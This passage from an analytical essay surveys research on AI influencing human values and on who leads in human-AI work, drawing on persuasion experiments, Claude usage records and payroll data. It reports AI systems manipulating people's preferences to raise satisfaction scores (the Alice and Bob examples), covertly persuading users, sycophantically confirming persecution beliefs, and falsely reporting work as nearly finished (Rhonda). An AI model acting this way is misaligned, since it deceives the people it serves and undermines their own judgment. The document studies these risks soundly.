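S stands for safety, U for usefulness to both sides, R for reversibility, D for the AI's freedom to develop, and C for conflict. The Greek letters are weights.

Chakraborty proves that society settles into a single stable state if the forces that restrain change are stronger than the forces by which people and AI boost each other. A version with two quantities shows why. Let H be people's viability and A the AI's development, and suppose that

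dH/dt = 1 − 2H + mA and dA/dt = 1 − 2A + mH

Restraint lowers each quantity at a rate of 2, while the other quantity raises it at a rate of m. If m is 1, both settle at 1. If m is 3, the increase outpaces the restraint and both grow without limit. The full model limits this growth, but the outcome can then depend on society's starting point. Governance strengthens the restraint, which makes a single stable state easier to reach.

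In a simulation with 1,225 starting points, 52.5% of them led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI and 7% to a state in which neither side gained much. Simulated societies that began with highly developed AI tended to end in domination. Removing governance cut the coexistence score from 0.991 to 0.320, but excessive governance cut it almost as far, to 0.352.

These percentages depend on which starting points Chakraborty chose, and he says the simulations do not measure real societies. The equations behind his proofs move society in whatever direction raises J fastest, so they assume coexistence keeps improving. Strict governance scores badly partly because the coexistence score counts the AI's development as a good in itself. The model also has no variable for anyone's values, so trust and legitimacy could both be high because AI had talked people into accepting it.

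### When the AI changes the judge

The main objection to all such proposals is that people are supposed to judge whether the new values are good, but the AI may have helped form the values they judge by. If so, their approval is very weak evidence that the new values are good. The promise that people will make the final decision also means less, because the AI will have influenced the people who decide.

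*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines the mechanism that Mitelut and colleagues warned of, in which a system satisfies people by changing what they want. In a hypothetical example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for fast food. Its developers have trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health will make her more satisfied than encouraging her to eat well.

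An invented example shows why this earns more points. At first Alice gives a healthy dinner 7 points and fast food 4. After two weeks of reassurance and fast food, she gives fast food 9 points and a healthy dinner only 5. The table compares the total points over ten weeks for an assistant that keeps to her request and one that changes her mind.

| Whose preferences count | Assistant that keeps to healthy dinners | Assistant that soothes her and orders fast food |
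|---|---|---|
| Alice's in each week | 70 | 80 |
| Alice's at the start | 70 | 40 |
| Alice's at the end | 50 | 90 |

Alice is honest throughout, and in a survey at the end she would say she is very happy with the second assistant. Carroll and colleagues argue that systems that recommend videos or products resemble the first row, because they learn from people's clicks at each moment. The usual way of training chatbots is closer to the last row, since people rate an answer after it has affected them. Assistance games have the same problem if a person's goal changes while the machine is inferring it.

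Judging a system by a person's starting preferences can also go wrong. If Alice had started out loving fast food and later wanted to eat better, a system optimized for her original preferences would try to change her back. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They also describe Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system optimized for his original ambition would keep encouraging him while he was miserable.

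Making systems plan only a short way ahead does not help much either. In another example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He would rate the first exposure −100, but it would turn him into a believer who rates each later one +100. His running total would be −100, then 0, then 100, so it would become positive at the third step. A system that planned only one step ahead would not show Bob the theories, but it would still choose clickbait, which attracts people at once and loses their trust later.

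Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences count. All of them either permit objectionable influence or forbid nearly all influence. One of their own proposals allows an AI to influence a person only if every version of that person that could result would be at least as satisfied as with no AI. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this condition.

Supporters of joint shaping can answer that teachers, friends and books also change the values people judge them by, and few would call a student's gratitude worthless for that reason. Carroll and colleagues are themselves cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. The objection shows only that approval is not enough. People also need to know how the approval arose and how strongly AI can influence them in practice.

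### How far AI can move opinions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with increasingly skilled human persuaders. Participants in Britain rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The table shows how much each group of human persuaders changed participants' ratings, compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

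| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics and could win up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practiced against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place.

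The AI's advantage came mainly from its speed. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited its messages to human length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them, and the total number of claims predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of the claims were false. In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, they gave about 21 pence more after talking to the AI and about 7 pence more after talking to a professional fundraiser.

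When the researchers contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. In the election studies described in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), about half of a chatbot's effect remained after a month in Britain, and a third in the United States.

In daily use, however, few people ask a chatbot to argue with them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved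 opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI's success at persuasion in studies has carried over to the outside world. These findings are more reassuring about elections than about values. The covert chatbot could try to persuade people only when one policy came up, whereas people consult assistants about their work, health and relationships, and Alice's assistant could comment on every dinner.

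### Four marks of legitimate change

Supporters of joint shaping need a way to tell good influence from bad. Four criteria are often suggested: the influence is open, people endorse it on later reflection, they can reverse it, and it is mutual.

Openness separates persuasion from manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) argues from autonomy that people cannot correctly understand why they hold a preference if they were unaware of the process that produced it. In the experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect on all 60 British policy issues, but a label alone did little.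 *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short general warning beforehand also helps.

However, openness would do little to limit the strongest influence measured so far, the open conversation, which moved people about 20 times as far as the covert argument. A person can know that the AI is trying to persuade them, read all 37 claims, and still have no time to check which are true.

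Testing whether people endorse their values on reflection would identify those who later feel misled. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, uses this kind of evidence to distinguish distorted values from genuine development. Its criteria include users saying that the AI talked them into a moral position, or that they resent having deferred to it. But Alice has no regrets, so this test would miss her.

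Asking Alice in advance would help. *Recognising the importance of preference change* discusses people's preferences about how their preferences should change, and Alice expressed one when she told the assistant to refuse her later requests. But earlier selves can be wrong. A bigot might ask an AI never to weaken his prejudices, and a rule that gave his earlier self a veto would protect them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes people who find out what they wanted all along from people whose values change. People who find out what they wanted are better informed than before, but when values change, neither self is better informed, so reflection alone may not settle which one is right.

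Chakraborty gives reversibility its own term in his score because it protects people from being trapped by a mistake. But reversible influence can still be objectionable, as in Carroll and colleagues' example, where Bob returns to his original views whenever the system stops influencing him. Some good changes also can't be reversed. For example, someone who learns that a friend has been lying to them cannot go back to trusting that friend as before. It is more useful to ask whether people could still reconsider, for instance because they still hear from those who disagree and can stop using the AI without losing their job or friends.

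The last mark, influence in both directions, distinguishes joint shaping from ordinary persuasion, but it is the weakest evidence of legitimacy. Two parties can lead each other astray, as when a chatbot learns to agree with its user and the user grows more certain because the chatbot agrees, without either gaining any understanding. An AI whose values any user could change would also be dangerous, because a criminal could talk it out of its objections. Legitimacy depends on whether the AI changes in response to good reasons and resists bad ones, and people should want the same of themselves.

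*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes similar requirements that become stricter as a system gains more power over people's preferences. It also proposes independent measures of well-being, which would help in Alice's case because her blood pressure does not depend on what she has come to think of fast food. But nobody has such a measure for whether a change in someone's politics or religion was an improvement.

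Openness and endorsement are most useful together. If Alice had known what the assistant was trying to do, and had welcomed the change beforehand and afterwards, its influence would be hard to tell from a good teacher's. Shaping each other's values would then be as legitimate as much of the influence people already have on one another.

### Why nobody has tested it over years

No study has yet followed people and an AI for years while the values of both could change. The persuasion experiments measured only how people changed after talking with chatbots instructed to argue for a position. A two-way study would need a model that retains what it learns from its participants. Companies retrain their leading models on data from very many users, so no participant could trace their own effect. Researchers could adapt a smaller open model to each person, but participants might well prefer a better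 chatbot.

The studies are also too short. Velez and colleagues ran theirs for eight weeks, and Hackenburg and colleagues' longest follow-up came ten months after the conversation. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) argues that a few conversations are unlikely to change strongly held views, so researchers may need to study many interactions over a long period. Developers would replace the model several times during a five-year study, and the researchers would have to decide whether participants still had the same partner.

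People's values also change without AI. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines how moral preferences shift over time and finds it hard to separate real changes of mind from inconsistent answers. A long study of AI's effect on values therefore needs a comparison group that doesn't use AI. People who don't use it are becoming harder to find, and even they will have friends, teachers and colleagues who do.

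Values are harder to measure than opinions about a policy. Someone may rate fairness 8 out of 10 before and after the study but mean something different by it the second time. To get consent, researchers would also have to tell participants that the AI might change their values, and the experiments on warnings suggest that doing so would weaken the effect.

Zeng and colleagues think that only an AI with at least human-level general ability could help to design shared values. A disappointing trial with today's chatbots would therefore not count against super co-alignment, and the first trial that could test the proposal would involve a system that people might no longer be able to correct.

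## Usage records and surveys on who leads

In experiments, researchers choose the task, the AI system and the people. AI companies hold records of what people do when no researcher has set them a task, and researchers have begun to search those records for signs of whether the person or the AI leads. The records cover far more people than any experiment, but they have no comparison group, and for privacy reasons researchers see almost none of the conversations.

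### How software labels a conversation

Most of this work relies on Clio, a tool that Anthropic built to study how people use its model, Claude. A language model answers a fixed list of questions about each conversation, such as how precise the user's request was. Clio then groups similar conversations and produces a short description of each group. Researchers see the descriptions, the size of each group and the mix of answers within it. If 900 people ask Claude to turn their notes into slides, researchers might learn that the AI did most of the work in 530 of those conversations, but they could not read the conversations to check.

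Researchers can use the Human Agency Scale from *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), a study of American jobs, to find out who leads. "Agency" here means only how much control and responsibility a person keeps while completing a task, not whether they formed the aim themselves. The table shows the five levels, the instructions the classifier received for each, and invented examples in which a tenant writes a letter of complaint.

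| Level | What the classifier looked for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H1: AI alone | The AI does the whole task by itself | The tenant asks for a letter and sends it unchanged |
| H2: Minimal human input | The AI needs a little input to do its best | The tenant adds a name and a date |
| H3: Equal partnership | The two together do better than either alone | The tenant and the AI take turns drafting |
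| H4: Human leads, AI assists | The AI needs human input to complete the task | The tenant decides what to claim, and the AI finds the words |
| H5: Complete human involvement | The AI cannot function without continuous human involvement | The tenant directs every sentence |

The instructions for H3 and H4 cause problems. A transcript cannot show whether a pair did better than either partner would have alone, so the classifier could only guess at H3. The instruction for H4 describes what the AI needs rather than who decides.

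### A quarter of a million chats

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, applied the scale to 249,834 conversations with Claude's chatbot between April 25 and May 9, 2026. The Stanford researchers wrote most of the questions, and Anthropic ran the analysis. Of the conversations the classifier could assess, it put 72% at H4, where the human leads, and 18.2% at H1 or H2, where people leave the work mostly or wholly to the AI. The remaining 10% or so were at H3 or H5. The share at H1 or H2 varied widely by task.

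| Task | Share at H1 or H2 |
|---|---|
| Creating presentation slides | 58.7% |
| Converting document formats | 53.3% |
| Creating spreadsheets | 42.9% |
| All tasks | 18.2% |
| Personal medical guidance | 4.9% |
| Fixing consumer hardware | 4.2% |

The last two rows show the weakness of the H4 label. A chatbot cannot press the buttons on a broken printer, so it needs its user at every step, and the conversation looks human-led even if the user is only carrying out the AI's plan. The same applies to a patient who describes her symptoms and then does what the chatbot recommends. The 72% therefore probably includes many conversations in which the AI made the decisions and the person carried them out.

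In 41% of the same conversations, however, users asked for the whole result at once without breaking the work into steps, usually with a fairly vague goal. This fits poorly with the idea that people are in charge. Shao and colleagues conclude that most users think in terms of "autonomous delegation rather than step-by-step management."

People got more involved when more was at stake. About a third of the conversations had no real task. Of the rest, 44% were consequential, meaning that they affected outsiders or were hard to undo, and 12% were high-stakes, such as contracts and regulatory filings. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for the least important tasks and 12.4 for the most important, and the share of users who took the AI's output without changes fell from 21% to 13%. However, users reworked the output in 60% of consequential conversations but only 52% of high-stakes ones, where they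 more often just asked for explanations. Shao and colleagues worry that oversight may weaken where it matters most. But users who asked for explanations may have been trying to understand a contract before signing it, which is a sensible way to oversee the AI's work.

About half the conversations contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer, and in 78.7% of those the user took steps to fix it. Users who challenged the AI's reasoning usually made progress. These results look much better than those of experiments in which people followed most of a chatbot's wrong answers, but the records mostly omit the errors that people accept, because a mistake the user never notices causes no friction.

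The labels have had little testing. Shao and colleagues tuned each question on ten conversations from a public collection of ChatGPT logs. Claude at first agreed with the researchers' own labels 56% of the time, and they rewrote the questions until it agreed every time on the same ten conversations. Even if Claude had matched every label on ten new conversations, its true accuracy could still be about 70%. The researchers had no way to check the labels on the Claude conversations.

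The analysis also leaves out Claude Code and Cowork, products in which Claude carries out long tasks largely by itself. Shao and colleagues note that such products account for a large and growing share of AI use at work.

### Anthropic's Economic Index

Anthropic has published its own figures since early 2025 in the Economic Index, a series of reports that sorts conversations into five types and groups these as "automation" or "augmentation". A conversation counts as automation if the user gives Claude a task and takes the result, or sends it back with short corrections until it is right. It counts as augmentation if the user learns something, develops a piece of work with Claude or gets feedback on their own work. These labels describe the style of a conversation, not whether the person was a cause of the result, which augmentation in the strict sense requires.

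| Claude's chatbot | Augmentation | Automation | Single request with little back-and-forth |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

These figures come from Anthropic's January report (2026). The first edition, by Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), gave a split of 57% to 43%, probably because it left out the few conversations that fit neither group. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as memory between conversations, may have encouraged more collaboration in autumn 2025, but it still thinks the underlying trend is toward automation.

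The chatbot's figures may also look more collaborative because automated work has moved elsewhere. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that by February 2026 coding was increasingly moving from the chatbot to the API, which lets other software use Claude. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic classified 77% of business API use as automation, compared with about half of chatbot conversations. An earlier Anthropic analysis of 500,000 coding interactions, reproduced in beSpacific's *Anthropic Economic Index*, classified 79% of Claude Code conversations as automation.

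The Index and the Human Agency Scale give different results for the same chatbot. The Index classed 45% of conversations as automation in November 2025, while the Stanford analysis classed 18.2% as left mostly or wholly to the AI the following spring. People's habits may have changed, but differing definitions explain at least part of the gap. Someone who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual is automating by Anthropic's definition. On the Stanford scale, the same person could be leading, because the AI needed the second instruction to finish the job.

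In its June 2026 report, Anthropic compared its products on a measure, introduced in January, that comes closer to showing who decides. A classifier rated from 1 to 5 how many of the choices in a conversation people left to Claude. Translation scored low because the text largely determines the answer, although people usually hand over the whole job. Building a website scored high because it involves many choices that the user did not specify.

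Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in the chatbot and Cowork combined for 26 of 31 kinds of output. The average difference was 0.37 points. About a third of it arose because people used Claude Code for different work, and the rest because they delegated more of the same work. For example, the typical conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chatbot or Cowork, but only one instruction from a person in Claude Code. People use stronger models in Claude Code, but the gap was still 0.26 points when both groups used Sonnet. Since Cowork is also built for long tasks, a comparison with the chatbot alone might show a larger difference.

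People seem to give up more decisions when they switch products than they did over a year of using the chatbot. This fits the prediction that partnership gives way to delegation task by task, but it is weak evidence of disempowerment. Someone who writes one careful instruction, reads the result and discards it if it is bad has delegated in the strict sense, but their session looks the same as that of someone who publishes the result unread and so lets the AI decide what it contains.

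One pattern in the same report favors augmentation. In conversations about the tasks of better-paid occupations, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much text per turn as it did for the worst-paid, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. At least in the chatbot and Cowork, people were not less involved when the AI did more work.

Anthropic employees have trouble keeping up with the work they delegate to AI agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical staff half their working week. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Anthropic is an extreme case, but because its staff understand the systems unusually well, other firms may find oversight harder once they use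 as many agents.

### Situational disempowerment

Who leads a task matters less if the person has a false picture of their situation. In *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere looked for "situational disempowerment" in 1.5 million conversations with Claude's chatbot from December 12 to 19, 2025. By their definition, people are disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

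Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might distort the person's beliefs by convincing them that the forest is only scrubland, or their values by pressuring them into thinking that economic needs should come first. It might also distort their action if they know what they think but are short of time and let it draft a public comment that misstates their view. Disempowerment in the wider sense is a loss of ability, but this definition concerns the outcome in one situation, so the person counts as situationally disempowered even if they could easily have written the comment themselves.

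A transcript seldom shows what someone values, so the researchers mainly rated a conversation's potential to cause each kind of distortion, from none to severe. Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. Severe potential for the other two kinds was rarer but still above 1 in 10,000. The rate of moderate or severe cases across all three kinds was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use.

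Such low rates are hard to measure. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 1 in every 2,000 ordinary conversations, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of about 0.05%, two thirds of the rate for severe distortion of beliefs. The researchers tested the classifier against human ratings, and over 95% of its ratings were within one step of the human's. That is a loose standard on a four-step scale, because confusing "moderate" with "severe" counts as agreement. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

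The AI agreed too readily in these conversations more often than it invented false information, which it rarely did. Some users suspected that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them, the AI emphatically confirmed it, and the users built on the confirmation. Others asked at every step what to say to a partner and apparently sent the AI's messages word for word. Some later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me." The researchers found signs that distorted beliefs had taken hold in 0.048% of conversations, and that people had acted against their values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the chatbot.

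Moderate or severe potential seems to have become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so the researchers measured the trend in over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The rise followed the release of two new models, but the release alone would not explain why it continued for months. More people were discussing sensitive topics, but the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in an AI. People may also have complained less about basic mistakes as models made fewer of them, which would make other conversations a larger share of the sample. The data are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

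Users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. They also rated conversations in which they had already adopted a false belief above average, but rated those in which they had acted against their values much lower, probably because the researchers identified many of these by the users' regret. These ratings are evidence for the worry that people cannot detect some kinds of influence on themselves, and they give companies a reason not to train models on immediate approval alone. However, users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer. Some users may also want to defer to the AI.

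### What people say they want

*Future of Work with AI Agents* drew on 1,500 workers and 52 AI experts and covered 844 tasks in 104 occupations. According to Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, the workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half the tasks, they wanted more human control than the experts thought technically necessary.

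Wheeler and colleagues extended the question to daily life. Between April and July 2026 they asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of a task they would hand over if an AI could do all of it. Each person considered one task from each of nine areas of life. People would hand over the entire task in 15% of answers and none of it in 16%. They were most willing to delegate communication, where they would hand over everything in 25.3% of answers, and least willing to delegate mental health and emotional support, where they would hand over nothing in 31.8%. People who trusted the AI more, had already used it for the task or expected to save money wanted to delegate more, while those who feared that their lives would become less fulfilling wanted to delegate less. Concern about privacy made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for these other factors.

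Respondents also described in their own words how the AI should work. They asked it to assist in two thirds of the descriptions, to act by itself in nearly half, and to do both in a quarter. Wheeler and colleagues call the preferred arrangement "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. Some answers fit this well, such as a request to approve appointments before the AI confirmed them. But respondents explicitly asked for review, approval or a final decision in only 8.8% of the descriptions. The others may have assumed they would have control, or may not have thought about it.

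These wishes differ from recorded behavior in several ways, although the surveys and the records cover different people.

- Workers most often wanted an equal partnership, but the Stanford classifier found at most one chat in ten that might qualify. Part of the difference comes from its strict definition of partnership.
- People who want to approve an AI's work may not have time to do so, as Anthropic's employees have found with their agents.
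- Many respondents would give AI no part in emotional support. Yet in *Who's in Charge?*, about 1 conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis, and users who had become strongly attached to Claude most often treated it as a substitute for a therapist.

People in distress at night may have nobody else to ask, so the last difference may reflect a lack of alternatives rather than a change of mind.

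### Feeling more capable

Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. All the main participants used a chatbot every day, most often ChatGPT. They kept video diaries, and researchers interviewed them for about two hours in their homes and offices. Google, which sells its own chatbot, funded the research.

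Participants most often reported that AI had made them better able to shape their lives. They felt more effective at tasks, clearer in their thinking, calmer, and better at dealing with other people. Fewer felt better able to deal with institutions, and most did not feel AI helped them influence government or the labor market. This pattern is consistent with gradual disempowerment, in which people manage their own affairs well while losing influence over society. However, participants might have felt powerless over politics without AI too.

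Errors did little to put people off. A business owner whom the researchers call Rhonda relied on a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself but kept using the chatbot, because she thought it had helped her with more important things, including leaving a religious cult. The visions that keep people in charge assume that people will take a task back from an AI that does it badly. Rhonda did so, but she continued to rely on the chatbot.

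People with unstable lives reported the largest gains. One participant, Angela, who had lost a parent and drifted away from her friends, described the chatbot as her nutritionist, adviser and "big sister". She credited it with helping her reverse prediabetes, leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. In *Who's in Charge?*, conversations with vulnerable users were also more likely to have the potential to disempower them, and advice to leave a partner was one of the typical patterns. A classifier could therefore flag Angela's conversations as a risk to her agency, even though she sees them as its source. Either assessment could be right, depending on whether the chatbot described her partner and manager accurately.

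Beacock and colleagues warn that the gains may be partly illusory or short-lived. Their sample is also one-sided, since people who felt worse for using AI would be less likely to use it daily.

Anthropic's June 2026 report compared such feelings with behavior by linking survey answers from about 9,700 users to a sample of up to 20 recent sessions each. Those who used Claude in the most automated way were the most optimistic about AI's effect on their work over the next year, including their pay and autonomy, and were more likely to believe that AI was making their skills more valuable. Overall, 68% reported learning more with AI, and heavy delegators were about as likely to report this as everyone else. Anthropic acknowledges that people's own assessments cannot rule out a loss of skill, and in withdrawal tests some people who had used AI overestimated their unaided performance.

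When asked what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years, over half the respondents described working with AI on something meaningful or having a career that still mattered. Just over half hoped AI would take over the tedious parts of their work, so some people wanted both. These hopes need not conflict if people can choose which parts of their work to give up.

### When the conversation ends

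Claude's users are unusual. About 30% of the survey respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. Women in the survey tended to automate less than men in similar occupations. People also use other chatbots for different purposes. More than 70% of ChatGPT conversations are not about work, according to research that Wheeler and colleagues cite. Anthropic classed about 35% of weekday conversations and just under 50% of weekend conversations in Claude's chatbot and Cowork as personal, though it counts coursework separately. Since the potential for disempowerment is highest in personal conversations, Claude's low rates may understate the problem on other chatbots.

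Anthropic also decides who can study its records, and it deletes ordinary conversations after a limited time. Outside researchers cannot reanalyze the same conversations with different questions. But the prompts behind *Who's in Charge?* are public, so another company could apply them to its own users' conversations.

Even a perfect classifier could not detect what people do after a conversation ends. Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot to draft a report on a skin lesion, and the conversation ends when the draft appears. She may rewrite half of it after looking at the photograph again, or sign it unread. The conversation would get the same label either way, and only the patient's file would show whether her judgment had made any difference.

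## Employment data on tasks, jobs and pay

Unlike records of conversations, payroll and tax records can show whether employers still hire the people whose work AI can do, and at what pay. Economists mostly interpret such data with a model in which a job is a set of tasks, some of which machines can take over.

### The task model

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) models automation as moving tasks from people to machines, which reduces the demand for labor. Automation also makes goods cheaper, so customers may buy more and employers may need more people for the remaining tasks. New tasks that people do better than machines bring some work back, which is called the reinstatement effect. A technology can also make people more productive at the tasks they keep. Economists often call this augmentation, but they use the term only for output per worker, not for who makes decisions.

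Suppose an economy spends the same amount on each of ten tasks, and workers do six of them. Workers receive 60% of all income. If machines take over one of the six, the workers' share falls to 50%, and their total pay falls unless output grows by at least 20% (0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6). If the technology also creates one new task for workers, they do six tasks out of eleven and receive about 55%, so output has to grow by only 10% to keep their total pay from falling.

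Acemoglu and Restrepo concluded from American industry data that employment had grown more slowly over three decades because machines displaced workers faster (especially in manufacturing), new tasks offset less of the loss, and productivity grew more slowly. Still, Autor and colleagues found in 2024 that most Americans work in specialties that have appeared since 1940.

### A hundred clerks

Labels on tasks are not enough to predict what happens to jobs. Suppose an office has 100 clerks who each process 10 files a day, and it buys an AI system that lets each clerk process 20. If customers still bring 1,000 files a day, the office needs only 50 clerks. If the service becomes cheaper and customers bring 2,500, it needs 125. The office adds clerks only if demand more than doubles.

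These numbers do not depend on how the system doubles output. It might make clerks twice as fast at every step, which economists would call augmentation, or it might take over steps that used to fill half their time, which they would call automation. Either could halve the staff or increase it by a quarter. The size of the staff also doesn't show who makes the decisions, since all 125 clerks might judge their own cases or just approve whatever the system recommends.

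### Young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) study AI and jobs using records from ADP, an American payroll company. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how susceptible their tasks are to language models and divided them into fifths.

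They found no general loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. They found no comparable gap among older workers.

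This gap opened because employers hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Those already in such jobs left or lost them less often than before. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that AI replaces knowledge learned from textbooks and written procedures, and complements knowledge gained through practice. If so, firms may be cutting the jobs where beginners get that practice, which would leave fewer people able to check AI output later.

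The economists also compared kinds of use, based on the labels "automation" and "augmentation" that Anthropic gives to conversations with Claude. An occupation one standard deviation higher on automation had employment growth about 10 percentage points lower among 22- to 25-year-olds. The difference was about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and under 2 points for older groups. Occupations with more augmentation had no such decline, and had slightly faster growth among workers over 40. This fits the view that the effect on employment depends on how AI is used. With Anthropic's more recent data, the automation result holds, but the pattern for augmentation is mixed.

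Base pay has hardly changed with exposure, though the data omit bonuses and shares, which matter most in the best-paid exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer an explanation from Autor and Thompson, who argue that pay depends on which tasks a machine takes over. If the clerks' system does the sorting and typing, the remaining work needs more expertise, so the office may employ fewer clerks at higher pay. If it makes the difficult judgments, more people can do the remaining work, and pay may fall. The two effects could cancel out across the economy. Employers may also be slow to change wages.

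### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and a firm that needs to save money can stop hiring beginners without laying anyone off. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and may have been cutting back. Either could produce a decline in beginners' employment that looks like an effect of AI.

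Over-hiring at technology companies explains little of the gap. Dropping computer occupations barely changed Brynjolfsson and colleagues' result, and dropping technology firms made it only slightly smaller. More broadly, exposed occupations did boom during the pandemic. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had undone the boom by November 2022, and the other 17 came later.

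The economists tested the remaining explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other respects. The table shows how much lower employment growth was for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap in percentage points | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 18 | Very unlikely |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 | Very unlikely |
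| Remote work | 15 | Very unlikely |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9 | Borderline |
| All three | 8 | Yes |

Interest rates make no difference here, partly because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. However, the measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mainly captures industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect on office work. Timing is a better argument against interest rates as the explanation, since the gap kept widening after rates had peaked. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a February reply to critics, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accepted that rates affect overall employment but not that they explain why hiring of beginners fell so much more.

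Education is a harder problem, because controlling for it halves the gap. Young graduates may be struggling for reasons other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may also be best at what colleges teach, in which case controlling for education hides part of AI's effect. The payroll data are not enough to separate these explanations.

The gap may also be smaller nationally. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller gap could be chance. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services and differ most on education, health and public administration. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms, so some young people may have found similar work at small ones. In their August 2026 summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment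 Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the patterns descriptive and do not claim to know how much of them AI caused.

### Danish workplaces that adopted AI

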